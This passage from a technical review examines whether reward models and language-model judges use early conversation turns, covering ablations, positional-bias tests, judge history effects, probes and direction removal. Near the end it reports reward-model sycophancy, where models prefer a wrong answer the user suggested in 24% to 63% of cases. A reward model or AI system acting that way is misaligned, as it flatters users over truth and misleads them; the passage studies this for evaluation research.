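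4. An extra loss, L_ID, averages the distances between the teacher's four blocks and the simulated ones, each divided by the length of the conversation. By default, it covers only the top layer.
5. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus η · L_ID, where η sets the strength of the imitation. Values near 1 worked best.

Training takes about 5% longer per batch. After training, the reward model scores conversations with ordinary causal attention and no extra computation, so most of the simulated attention is never used in scoring. The exception is the last token's attention within its own conversation. The causal mask removes none of it, so the extra loss directly changes how that token divides its attention between the history and the reply.

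The resulting reward model was more accurate, averaging 68.1% over six tests, up from 64.8%. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%. Zang then used the model to train chatbots with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model. Excluding ties, which made up 39% of the helpfulness comparisons, the new chatbots won 60.7% of comparisons on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summaries. Against the strongest competing method, they won 52.7–57.6%.

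Zang also removed parts of the extra loss. The table shows win rates (%) against the chatbot trained on an ordinary reward model, and accuracy (%) on RMB, a reward model benchmark.

| Training | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | RMB, helpfulness | RMB, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | – | – | 56.71 | 56.63 |
| full distillation | 60.66 | 65.63 | 57.11 | 59.07 |
| without attention within a conversation | 52.45 | 57.23 | 57.19 | 57.04 |
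| without attention between conversations | 58.44 | 62.98 | 57.86 | 58.22 |

Removing the part that covers attention within a conversation lowered the average win rate by 8.3 points, while removing the part that covers attention between the two conversations lowered it by 2.4. On RMB, the columns show drops of 1.0 and less than 0.1 points, although Zang lists 1.48 and 0.55. Zang infers that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the candidates token by token. This is plausible, but attention within a conversation also includes the reply's attention to itself, so the improvement may not come from attention to the prompt.

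Another of Zang's ablations casts doubt on the role of causal attention. A DeBERTa teacher without SNLI training has the same full attention as one with it, but using it gave win rates of only 54.1% and 61.3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from what the teacher learned about relations between sentences. None of these figures shows whether the history moves the margin more after distillation than before. Training on pairs of short sentences is also unlikely to have taught the teacher which remark in turn 1 bears on a reply in turn 8.

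### Removal and contradiction

If the history is the same for every candidate, an ablation can at least test whether the model uses it to rank them. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran this test for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, with the question playing the role of the history. Their reward models estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. Outcome models score the whole solution, while process models score each step, and for these the researchers used the last step's score.

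They removed the question, paired the solutions with a different question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also removed the first or last half of each solution. To test the effect on ranking, they had a language model write several solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four collections of problems.

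| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Different question | First half removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
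| Llama process model | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

For the smaller Skywork model, removing the question reduced the gain from selection by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. But the full gain was only 2.1 points, so it had little room to fall. With the Llama outcome model, selection gained 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, or nearly 30%. The differences for the Skywork models are also close to noise. On one collection of 500 problems, selection with the smaller model solved three more problems without the question than with it.

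Changing the question had much stronger effects than removing it. With a different question, the solutions the Llama models chose were slightly worse than those obtained without selection. Xu and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the scores of 32 solutions per problem. Removing the question changed the scores least, substituting a different question changed them more, and altering numbers changed them most, especially on simple word problems. These changes may partly cancel when solutions to the same problem are compared.

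Removing the question and changing its numbers to contradict the solution test different things. Removal measures how much the question adds to the information already in the solution, which is often little because worked solutions tend to restate the numbers and the task. Changing the numbers tests whether the reward model compares the question with the solution, since a model that ignored the question would give the same score either way.

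The strong reaction to contradictions is also mostly what we should expect from a good grader. A solution that was right for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones, so its score should change. If every candidate answers a question other than the one asked, all are wrong and no ranking is better than another, so the fall to 24.0% is not evidence of a fault.

Unlike a maths solution, a good reply in a dialogue often doesn't show what was said in the early turn that makes it good, as with the safe snack recipe. Removing the history should therefore affect the score more than removing a maths question does, provided that the model has learned to use the history.

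To test whether a reward model uses the earlier turns of a conversation, the experimenter should change those turns and keep the user's latest message. Replacing the whole history with another conversation's would also replace the latest message. The reply would no longer fit that message, so the score would change a lot even if the model ignored the earlier turns.

### Wrong prompts, related prompts and the choice between replies

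In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each reply fixed and changed the prompt, showing how a reward model's reaction depends on the type of mismatch between the two. The table gives the range of results for their six main reward models, all with seven to eight billion parameters, on prompts from the rating dataset HelpSteer2. Score changes are in standard deviations of the original scores.

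| Prompt shown with the reply | Change in score |
|---|---|
| the same task in other words | 0.12–0.23, in either direction |
| a broader question that includes the original | falls by 0.67–1.19 |
| part of the original question | falls by 0.70–1.29 |
| a related task | falls by 1.08–2.55 |
| one of the four most similar prompts in the dataset, by embedding | falls by 1.16–3.31 |
| a random prompt | falls by 1.09–3.65 |

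Swapping in a random prompt changed Tulu-3's scores least and lowered the other five models' scores by more than three standard deviations. A reply scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four random ones in 88–99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. When the same polite stock reply replaced every real one, the original prompt gave the highest score in 19–21% of cases. The fall in score therefore comes from the mismatch between prompt and reply, not from some prompts scoring well with any reply.

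The near misses are more relevant to long dialogues than the random prompts. A reply that overlooks turn 1 still answers the latest message, so it resembles the answer to a slightly different question. In most models, the fall was only about a third as large for near misses as for random prompts. Lu and colleagues varied the reply instead of the prompt and found that an ordinary reward model could not tell a reply that drifted slightly from one that stayed on topic.

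All these figures are changes in the score of one reply. An unrelated prompt makes both candidates irrelevant, so both scores may fall by three standard deviations while the margin between them stays the same. This may be why Mao and colleagues found that a reward model's margins changed little with other prompts, even though scores in *Poolwise* changed a lot.

The appendix to *Poolwise* also reports how steeply the score rises with the human rating among replies to the same prompt. A slope of 0.5 means that a reply rated one standard deviation higher scores half a standard deviation higher. A slope of zero means that differences in score no longer follow differences in rating. The table gives results for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with 378 single-turn prompts and four rated replies to each.

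| Reward model | Fall in score, random prompt | Slope, own prompt | Slope, generic instruction | Slope, random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-8B | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

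The generic instruction, a short text such as "Please respond.", replaced every prompt. With this change, three models kept between a third and a half of their slope, and the other three lost all of it. Two of those three tended to give higher scores to replies that people had rated lower. How the models rank replies to a single question therefore depends heavily on the question.

This is good evidence that reward models use the user's latest message, but it does not show whether they use earlier turns, because these prompts had none. Part of the loss may also come from unfamiliar input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that a fixed instruction may be unlike the text the models were trained on.

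#### The part of the score that cancels

The models also needed the original prompts to identify which prompts had received good replies. With the original prompts, the average score of a prompt's replies correlated with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. A prompt's average score cancels out when the scores of two replies to that prompt are subtracted, so these correlations don't measure how the model chooses between them.

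Subtracting a prompt's average reward score from the scores of its replies matters when developers compare scores across conversations, for example to keep the best 30% of a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated other replies to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those replies from the scores of the rated replies. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

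All six models lost quality in this way, including three trained on preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain this shared part of the score, but in these models the shared part still contains useful information about quality. This makes it slightly less worrying to use such models to compare whole conversations with different histories, although the test used single-turn prompts.

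### Removing the earlier turns of a dialogue

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed real conversation history. They took 163 multi-turn conversations from HelpSteer2 and rescored the final replies with 14 reward models and three language-model judges, after removing either everything before the user's latest message or only the assistant's earlier replies. All inputs fit within the models' length limit, so truncation cannot explain the results.

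Removing everything except the latest message changed scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. In the six main models, this is roughly three to six times the effect of rewording a prompt, but far less than the drop most of them showed when given a random prompt. Removing only the assistant's replies changed scores by 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations in all but one case. The history before the latest message therefore affects the scores of current reward models, at least in conversations of this length.

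The DPA model is the exception, and its results suggest that deleting messages can have side effects. Its scores moved by 0.70 standard deviations when everything before the latest message was removed, but by 1.40 when only the assistant's replies were removed. The first deletion includes those replies and more, so lost information alone is unlikely to explain the bigger change. The model is probably reacting to the unusual form of the input, a row of user messages without answers.

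The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the other models. The latest message may also make no sense without the earlier ones. If a user asks for a shorter version, deleting the history leaves nothing to shorten, so any model that reads the message should change its score.

These shifts are in the scores of single replies, so they do not show whether any ranking changed. If removing the history lowers both candidates' scores by 0.8, the reward model could still be ranking them on the final turn alone. Each HelpSteer2 prompt comes with two rated replies, so the same experiment could also have measured the change in the margin between their scores. It would still need conversations in which an early turn affects which reply is better, because in a random sample a small average change in margin could just as well mean that the early turns were irrelevant.

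### The last turn and the last tokens

An ablation can also shorten the reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening part of both replies in every training pair and left the prompts intact. They then trained a small reward model, built on Gemma 2B, on the shortened pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, by how much of each reply they kept.

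| Training data | Whole reply | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Training on half of each reply worked about as well as training on all of it, and sometimes better. The pattern is not limited to text from language models, since people wrote the replies in SHP. In separate tests on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with whole replies and 70.5% with only the first tenth of each reply.

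Qi and colleagues also shortened the replies at scoring time. They scored them with the implicit reward from a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs and yields such a reward for any reply. This reward agreed with the human labels more often as they included more of the reply, but agreement was already well above chance for short openings.

Accuracy in individual categories changed much more than the totals, which makes the exact figures less reliable. When the researchers discarded the second half of every reply, accuracy on reasoning rose from 60% to 84% with the RLHFlow data, while accuracy on chat fell from 81% to 73% with the Skywork data. The results show that the opening of a reply often reveals the label, through the answer itself, a refusal or the style, but they don't show that the second half has no value.

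This suggests another explanation for Zang's masking curve. If much of the information that distinguishes two replies is in their first sentences, accuracy should stay level while the mask covers the history and drop sharply when it reaches the reply. The drop would reflect where the useful text is in HH-RLHF pairs and could occur in a model with no preference for late tokens.

It also shows why the last turn and the last tokens need separate tests. A 300-token reply begins almost 300 tokens before the position where a scalar reward model computes its score. A model that favoured only the last few dozen tokens would miss much of what predicts the label, so preference training strongly rewards using the whole reply and the message it answers. It rewards using earlier turns much less. A reward model can therefore learn to use text from several hundred tokens back and still give almost no weight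 to turn 1.

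## Language-model judges and faults placed at different turns

A scalar reward model must score the conversation in a single pass, whereas a language-model judge can list the user's requests and quote turn 1 before giving a verdict. This might reduce the neglect of early turns. A judge's verdicts are also easier to examine, because its output can identify the turn at fault. All the evidence in this section comes from such judges or from language models in general, not from scalar reward models.

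### What a judge gains by writing

A judge also predicts from the last position. At each step it takes the top-layer hidden state h_t at the latest token and multiplies it by a learned vector u_v for every word v in its vocabulary. If the next word is the verdict, the log odds of "A" against "B" are

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) · h_t.

A judge that gives its verdict immediately computes it the same way a scalar reward model computes its score, so the judge depends just as heavily on its last hidden state.

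When a judge writes an analysis before its verdict, each word of the analysis becomes part of its input. In the nut-allergy example, a sentence such as "the user has a nut allergy" would put the allergy a few dozen tokens before the verdict instead of several thousand. The judge can also attend to turn 1 while writing one sentence and to turn 4 while writing the next. An evaluator can tell the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn.

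But the judge has to find the allergy before it can quote it, and its attention to turn 1 is subject to the same positional biases. It also has to connect the allergy to a question about snacks, which seemed to be the harder step in Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' tests. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists context-ignorant judgments, in which the judge fails to base its verdict on the text it was given, among the common failures on long inputs. Its tasks used long reference texts, not dialogues, but they show that a judge can write out a verdict and still neglect the context.

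### The same fault in every turn

The cleanest test for position bias starts with a sound dialogue of ℓ turns. The experimenter makes ℓ copies, puts an equally serious fault in a different turn of each, and has the judge score each copy separately. If position makes no difference, the score should fall by the same amount for every copy. If the judge only answers "faulty" or "sound", the experimenter compares detection rates across turns instead.

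Write S(ℓ, k) for the average fall in score when the fault is in turn k. The positional bias relative to the first turn is

PB(ℓ, k) = S(ℓ, k) − S(ℓ, 1).

Setting k = ℓ compares the last turn with the first. If a fault lowers the score by 0.6 in the last turn and by 0.2 in the first, the bias is 0.4 in favour of the last turn. A negative value would mean that the first turn counts for more. Comparing only the two ends would miss a judge that gives less weight to faults in the middle turns, so k should also take the values in between. ℓ should stay fixed, because a judge pays less attention to each turn in a longer dialogue.

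This test suits the scoring of whole conversations. It requires only scores, so it would work unchanged on a scalar reward model. However, the fault must be equally serious in every position, given the rest of the dialogue. For example, a wrong answer in turn 2 that the assistant corrects in turn 3 deserves a smaller penalty than one in turn 8 that nobody corrects.

### Unsafe remarks in spoken dialogues

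*LALM-as-a-Judge* applies this design to safety. The researchers took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, counting each speaker's utterance as one turn. GPT-4o wrote unsafe versions of each turn, covering eight kinds of unsafe content, such as harassment or deception, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser voiced these versions, and the researchers put each one into its otherwise unchanged dialogue, producing 24,000 unsafe dialogues. Five people who rated a sample of 160 dialogues recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but also flagged about 15% of the safe ones.

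The judges gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. They worked from a transcript, a recording or both. The researchers defined sensitivity as the smallest average fall in score at any of the five severity levels:

Sensitivity = min over i of (s_0 − s_i),

where s_0 is the mean score of the safe dialogues and s_i is the mean score at severity i. They computed this separately for each position of the unsafe turn and subtracted the value for the first turn from the value for the last. To summarise the results over dialogues of different lengths, they averaged the absolute size of this difference. The table shows three results with accurate transcripts. The last column divides the difference by the judge's overall sensitivity, because a judge that never reacts to anything would have no positional bias either.

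| Judge | Input | Overall sensitivity | Last turn against first, absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-Audio | transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2-Audio | transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 | 1.27 |

Llama was the most sensitive judge, but its scores also depended heavily on where the unsafe turn was. The researchers describe a trade-off between sensitivity and consistency across positions. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since adding the recording made Qwen's positional difference ten times larger but barely changed its sensitivity. The researchers suggest that combining audio with text makes the input longer and strengthens the effect of position. That cannot fully explain the effect, because position also strongly affected Llama, which read only text.

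Audio's effect varied by model. When given only the recording, MERaLiON, which compresses speech into far fewer tokens, ranked the severity levels about equally well whether the unsafe turn came first or last. Transcription errors lowered Llama's sensitivity from 0.457 to about 0.28 when it was given transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper, even though Whisper got at most about 5% of the words wrong.

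The averages of absolute differences show how much position matters, but not whether early or late turns count more. The researchers mention heavier weighting of recent turns as one possible cause. Chance also inflates these averages, because random differences in opposite directions don't cancel, and only a dozen of the original dialogues had ten turns. The exact values are also uncertain, since a second analysis in the same paper, which added more models, gives Qwen2-Audio a sensitivity of −0.015 on transcripts instead of 0.229.

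The faults may not have been equally serious in every position. GPT-4o wrote new wording for each turn, and the other speaker carried on without reacting to the fault. A threat in turn 1 can sound like a joke if nine friendly turns follow it, but nothing softens a threat in the last turn, so a judge could reasonably treat the two differently.

These results also don't show whether written reasoning reduces positional bias. The researchers tried five prompts and selected the best one for each judge and type of input. For the three rows in the table, the selected prompts either requested a score directly or supplied scored examples, and none included an instruction to reason step by step.

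An unsafe remark is also easier to judge than the almond snack. The remark is unsafe on its own, but the judge can only see that the snack is unsafe by connecting it to the allergy mentioned in another turn. A judge that shows no positional bias in this test could still miss the allergy.

### Finding the faulty round

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to name the turn that contained the fault. Each item in the benchmark has two conversations about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical text or company report. One conversation is sound, and the other has exactly one faulty assistant reply. There are seven kinds of fault. Some are visible within a single exchange, such as refusing a question that the document answers. Two kinds, contradicting an earlier claim and forgetting an instruction the user gave near the start, depend on earlier turns.

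GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so a judge couldn't find the fault by looking for the only difference between them. It then checked that the fault was in the planned round and that the document supported everything else. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after these checks and later filtering.

The judges wrote an analysis, then named the faulty round, the kind of fault and the better conversation. They got credit only if all three answers were right. Tang and colleagues rated the 21 judges by fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge plays against each pair and wins by answering correctly:

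P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_pair − R_judge)/400)).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762. On a pair rated 1,500, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 93% chance of a fully correct answer and gpt-oss-20b a 1% chance. The best judges can therefore locate a single fault in a multi-turn conversation. Some of the ranking reflects self-preference, since GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead.

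*RankJudge* breaks down accuracy by subject, kind of fault and the simulated user's behaviour, but not by the position of the faulty round, so it can't show whether judges miss early faults more often than late ones. The benchmark records the faulty round of every pair, so accuracy by position would be easy to calculate. The comparison would have to be between faults of the same kind, because a contradiction or a forgotten instruction can't occur in round 1. If those faults were harder to spot than others, later rounds would look harder even for a judge without positional bias.

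In one appendix example, a pair about a company's annual report, the fault was in round 2, but six of the 21 judges blamed round 3. This could reflect recency bias, but a single pair chosen to illustrate the scoring is not evidence of a general one.

In a more systematic pattern, the weakest judges labelled far too many faults as evasion (talking around the question). They mislabelled many contradictions this way, perhaps because they had not compared the reply with earlier turns. But they also mislabelled many needless refusals and badly organised answers, which a judge can recognise without any earlier turn, so this pattern doesn't point to neglect of the history either.

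The benchmark offers some evidence that writing more doesn't necessarily make a judge better. GPT-5.5 averaged 934 tokens per item, while many judges with middling ratings produced 7,000 to 10,000. Tang and colleagues also tried four new prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, which had done worse than expected. One required it to check whether the faulty reply conflicted with anything the assistant had said earlier. None of the prompts made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This makes it doubtful that an instruction to look back is enough, although the test measured accuracy on all seven kinds of fault together.

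In a smaller experiment with 100 pairs, the judges rated each conversation on its own on a scale from 1 to 10, which is closer to what a reward model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the sound conversations over 4 points higher on average than the faulty ones, while the gap for the three weakest judges was under 1 point. Grouping these gaps by the round that contains the fault would give a close equivalent of S(ℓ, k).

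### Why swapping the candidates doesn't help

Judges that compare two candidates often have an answer-order bias. Evaluators usually correct for it by showing the candidates in both orders and averaging the results, but this does not correct for a judge's neglect of the first turn.

Suppose a judge's log odds of choosing reply A are m(h) + s when A comes first and m(h) − s when it comes second, where m(h) is the judge's real preference given the history h and s is a bonus for the first position. Averaging over both orders gives m(h), which removes s. In the nut-allergy example, let m(h) be 0.5 in favour of the almond snack and s be 0.8. The log odds for the almond snack are then 1.3 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, so the verdict depends on the order. The average is 0.5, so after averaging the judge consistently recommends the almond snack.

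The error remains because the history is in the same place in both prompts. If the judge ignores turn 1, m(h) is the same with or without the allergy, whatever the order of the replies. Such a judge could still get a perfect score on a consistency test. When the candidates are whole conversations, swapping them moves each one as a block, so turn 1 still comes before turn 8.

The same limit applies to methods that remove answer-order bias inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, present one that makes two changes to how the model processes the candidates:

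1. It lets the tokens of each candidate attend to the other candidate, whichever comes first in the prompt.
2. It assigns the candidates' positions by how relevant they are to the token doing the attending, as measured by attention, and ignores their order in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues prove that the output then doesn't depend on the order of the candidates. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. But someone first has to specify which parts of the input have no meaningful order. These include two candidate replies but not the turns of a dialogue, because a later message can correct an earlier one.

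### When history has too much influence

A judge can also be influenced by earlier turns that it should ignore. To save money, evaluators sometimes send many unrelated items through one chat, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts each time it gives a new one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect later ones. Twelve language models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They saw each item either in a fresh chat or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier answered questions. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

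The earlier exchanges changed the majority answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was about 29% for code and 6% for meals. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each majority came from only ten runs. Relative to its spread, the average shift was about twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied in a fresh chat. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty.

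The direction of the effect is less clear than its existence. By Temkit's own formula, all three kinds of history made the models more lenient on average, although the paper describes the effect as a pull towards the answer that dominates the history. A history of mostly "no" made "no" about 11 percentage points less common, a balanced history made it 10 points less common, and a history of mostly "yes" made "yes" about 5 points more common. The paper's examples also fit a shift towards leniency. In one, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment all ten times in a fresh chat and accepted it all ten times after a run of mostly "no" answers.

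Temkit also tested position by placing five exchanges with mostly "no" answers at the start of a 50-exchange history, at the end, or spread throughout. The share of "no" answers shifted by −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the other 45 exchanges were balanced evaluations, which have a large effect of their own. With 50 balanced exchanges and the same kind of items, the same two small models shifted by −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38. The five mostly "no" exchanges apparently added almost nothing to that effect, so moving them could hardly make a difference.

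Replacing the balanced evaluations with 50 factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", reduced the shifts to −0.05 and −0.18. Most of the effect therefore comes from having judged other items, not from the length of the chat. A fault-placement test with a judge should use a fresh chat for every copy of the dialogue. Otherwise the verdict on the copy with a fault in turn 1 could affect the verdict on the copy with a fault in turn 2, which would look like an effect of position.

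## Tracing the score inside the model

An ablation can show that deleting turn 1 hardly changes a reward model's choice, but it can't show why. The information may never have reached the final hidden state, or it may have reached it and received almost no weight in the score. New readout weights could fix only the second problem. Researchers need to examine a model's hidden states to find out which problem it has. Most of the evidence so far comes from scalar reward models that score single replies to single questions, and the rest comes from reward models for mathematics and from language models in general.

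### Containing information and using it

Tracing an early remark through the model means establishing whether the final hidden state contains information about it, whether the score depends on that information, and how the information got there.

Suppose that the final hidden state in the nut-allergy example has only two entries. The first measures charm. The second is 1 if the reply violates a dietary restriction that the user mentioned, and 0 otherwise. The almond snack (reply A) and the safe snack (reply B) then give

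h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (1.4, 0).

With the readout weights w = (1, −0.1) and no added constant, the scores are

r_A = 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and r_B = 1.4.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether they contain particular information. Here a probe could detect the violation every time from the second entry. But the violation lowers reply A's score by only 0.1, while the reply's charm gives it a 0.6 advantage. Changing the second weight to −0.7 would put the safe snack ahead, 1.4 to 1.3. If the second entry were 0 for both replies, no choice of weights could do this.

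Neither h_A nor w shows whether the information reached the final marker directly from turn 1 or through the word "almonds".

### What probes find in reward models

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to test what the final hidden states of reward models contain. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state h at the end token. It computes

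label probabilities = softmax(h W_c),

where the matrix W_c has one column for each label. The labels came from existing datasets of replies rated on six qualities. The easy version has two labels per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. The table compares a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the benchmark's baseline for the same language model. The figures are the probes' accuracy in per cent.

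| Version | Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | GPM reward model | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| easy | baseline | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| hard | GPM reward model | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| hard | baseline | 75.6 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 |

The reward model's hidden states contain clearly more information about harmlessness than the baseline's, and slightly more about most other qualities. The high figures for complexity are less informative than they seem, because a probe's accuracy has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Five other reward models, built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, all scored exactly 90.9% on the easy version, most likely because their probes gave the most common label almost every time.

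Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train a chatbot. Reward models with higher probe accuracy produced better chatbots, with correlations above 0.8 for all six qualities. This doesn't prove that the scores use what the probes detect, since more training data could improve both probe accuracy and the chatbots.

They also tried to identify which qualities a particular score relies on. For each quality, they grouped the hidden states of labelled examples into clusters and measured the distance from a new hidden state to the centre of each cluster:

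d_i = ‖h − c_i‖.

They interpret a short distance as reliance on that quality. But the distance counts every component of h equally, including those that have zero weight in w. In the two-entry example, it would give a violation ten times the weight that the readout does. The distance works better as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. When Wang and colleagues skipped training samples that were far from every centre, the resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with ordinary training and 54% when they skipped the same number of samples at random.

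None of the six probes concerns earlier turns. To build one that does, an experimenter could write many conversations in which a user states a restriction in turn 1 and the last reply either respects or violates it. Each reply would have to appear both after a restriction it respects and after one it violates, so that the probe couldn't succeed from the reply alone. Moving the restriction to turn 4 and then turn 7 would show whether the information reaches the final hidden state less reliably from some turns than from others. If a linear probe failed, the hidden state might still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

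### Removing a direction

A more direct test of use is to remove the information from the hidden state and see whether the score changes. Fein and colleagues did this for several biases in five scalar reward models. They took the hidden state at the last real token for two sets of examples, one with a feature and one without it, and computed the direction that separates the averages:

p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it), scaled to length 1.

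They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

With α = 1, which they used in almost all experiments, the edit removes the entire component of h along p. For a linear readout, the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). If w · p is zero, the hidden state may contain the feature, but the score doesn't use it. In the allergy example, p = (0, 1), and removing the component along p raises the almond snack's score from 1.9 to 2.0, which reverses the 0.1 penalty for the violation.

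#### The order of answer options

In the tests where they found deviations of 2 to 28%, Fein and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in a multiple-choice question. They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence, with the correct one first or last. For the multiple-choice questions, they removed a set of directions representing the selected answer's position (A, B, C or D).

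The table shows the results for school mathematics, where the bias was largest. Spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, and gap is the difference in accuracy between the first and last positions. Both are in percentage points.

| Reward model | Spread, before | Spread, after | Gap in a sentence, before | Gap in a sentence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
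| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 24.3 | 19.1 |

In the multiple-choice tests, the removal significantly reduced the spread for three models: DeBERTa, Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. The group given in the paper's discussion partly differs from the one in its tables. The improvement was large only for DeBERTa, an older model that did no better than chance on ordinary maths answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three Skywork models had a spread of 2 points or less before the removal.

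DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if reading the score from the last token always caused a recency bias. But these results concern the order of options within a single text, not the order of turns.

The removed directions also encoded more than position. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average margin between chosen and rejected replies on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell by about a third, from 10.68 to 6.94, but accuracy barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.3%. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

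#### Biases that one direction doesn't capture

The same method worked well for two other biases. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct maths answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing a length direction raised accuracy in the verbose case to 75.5%. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing an uncertainty direction nearly eliminated the penalty.

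Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy, which here means preferring an answer because the user suggested it. They took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing useful agreement or causing other harm. They also found weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, and consider these preferences too complex for a simple linear correction.

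The sycophancy result shows that a user's statement can change which answer a reward model prefers, at least when the statement is in the latest message. It also suggests that respect for a user's earlier remarks would be hard to isolate as one direction, because whether a reply violates a remark depends on both the remark and the reply, much as agreement does.

Removing a direction also doesn't fix neglect, because while it can stop the score from depending on a feature, it can't make the score depend more on the allergy.

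### Attention weights as shares of the score

Probes and removed directions show what is in the final hidden state, but not which part of the conversation put it there. A cheap way to look for the source is to use the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the reward for a whole reply is divided among its tokens. The method takes the last layer's attention from the final token, averages it over the attention heads, and gives token i the share

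share_i = α_i × r,

where α_i is the average weight on that token and r is the score. Chan and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to 1 over the reply alone, so the history gets no share. To study turns, an experimenter could leave out this step and add up the weights within each turn.

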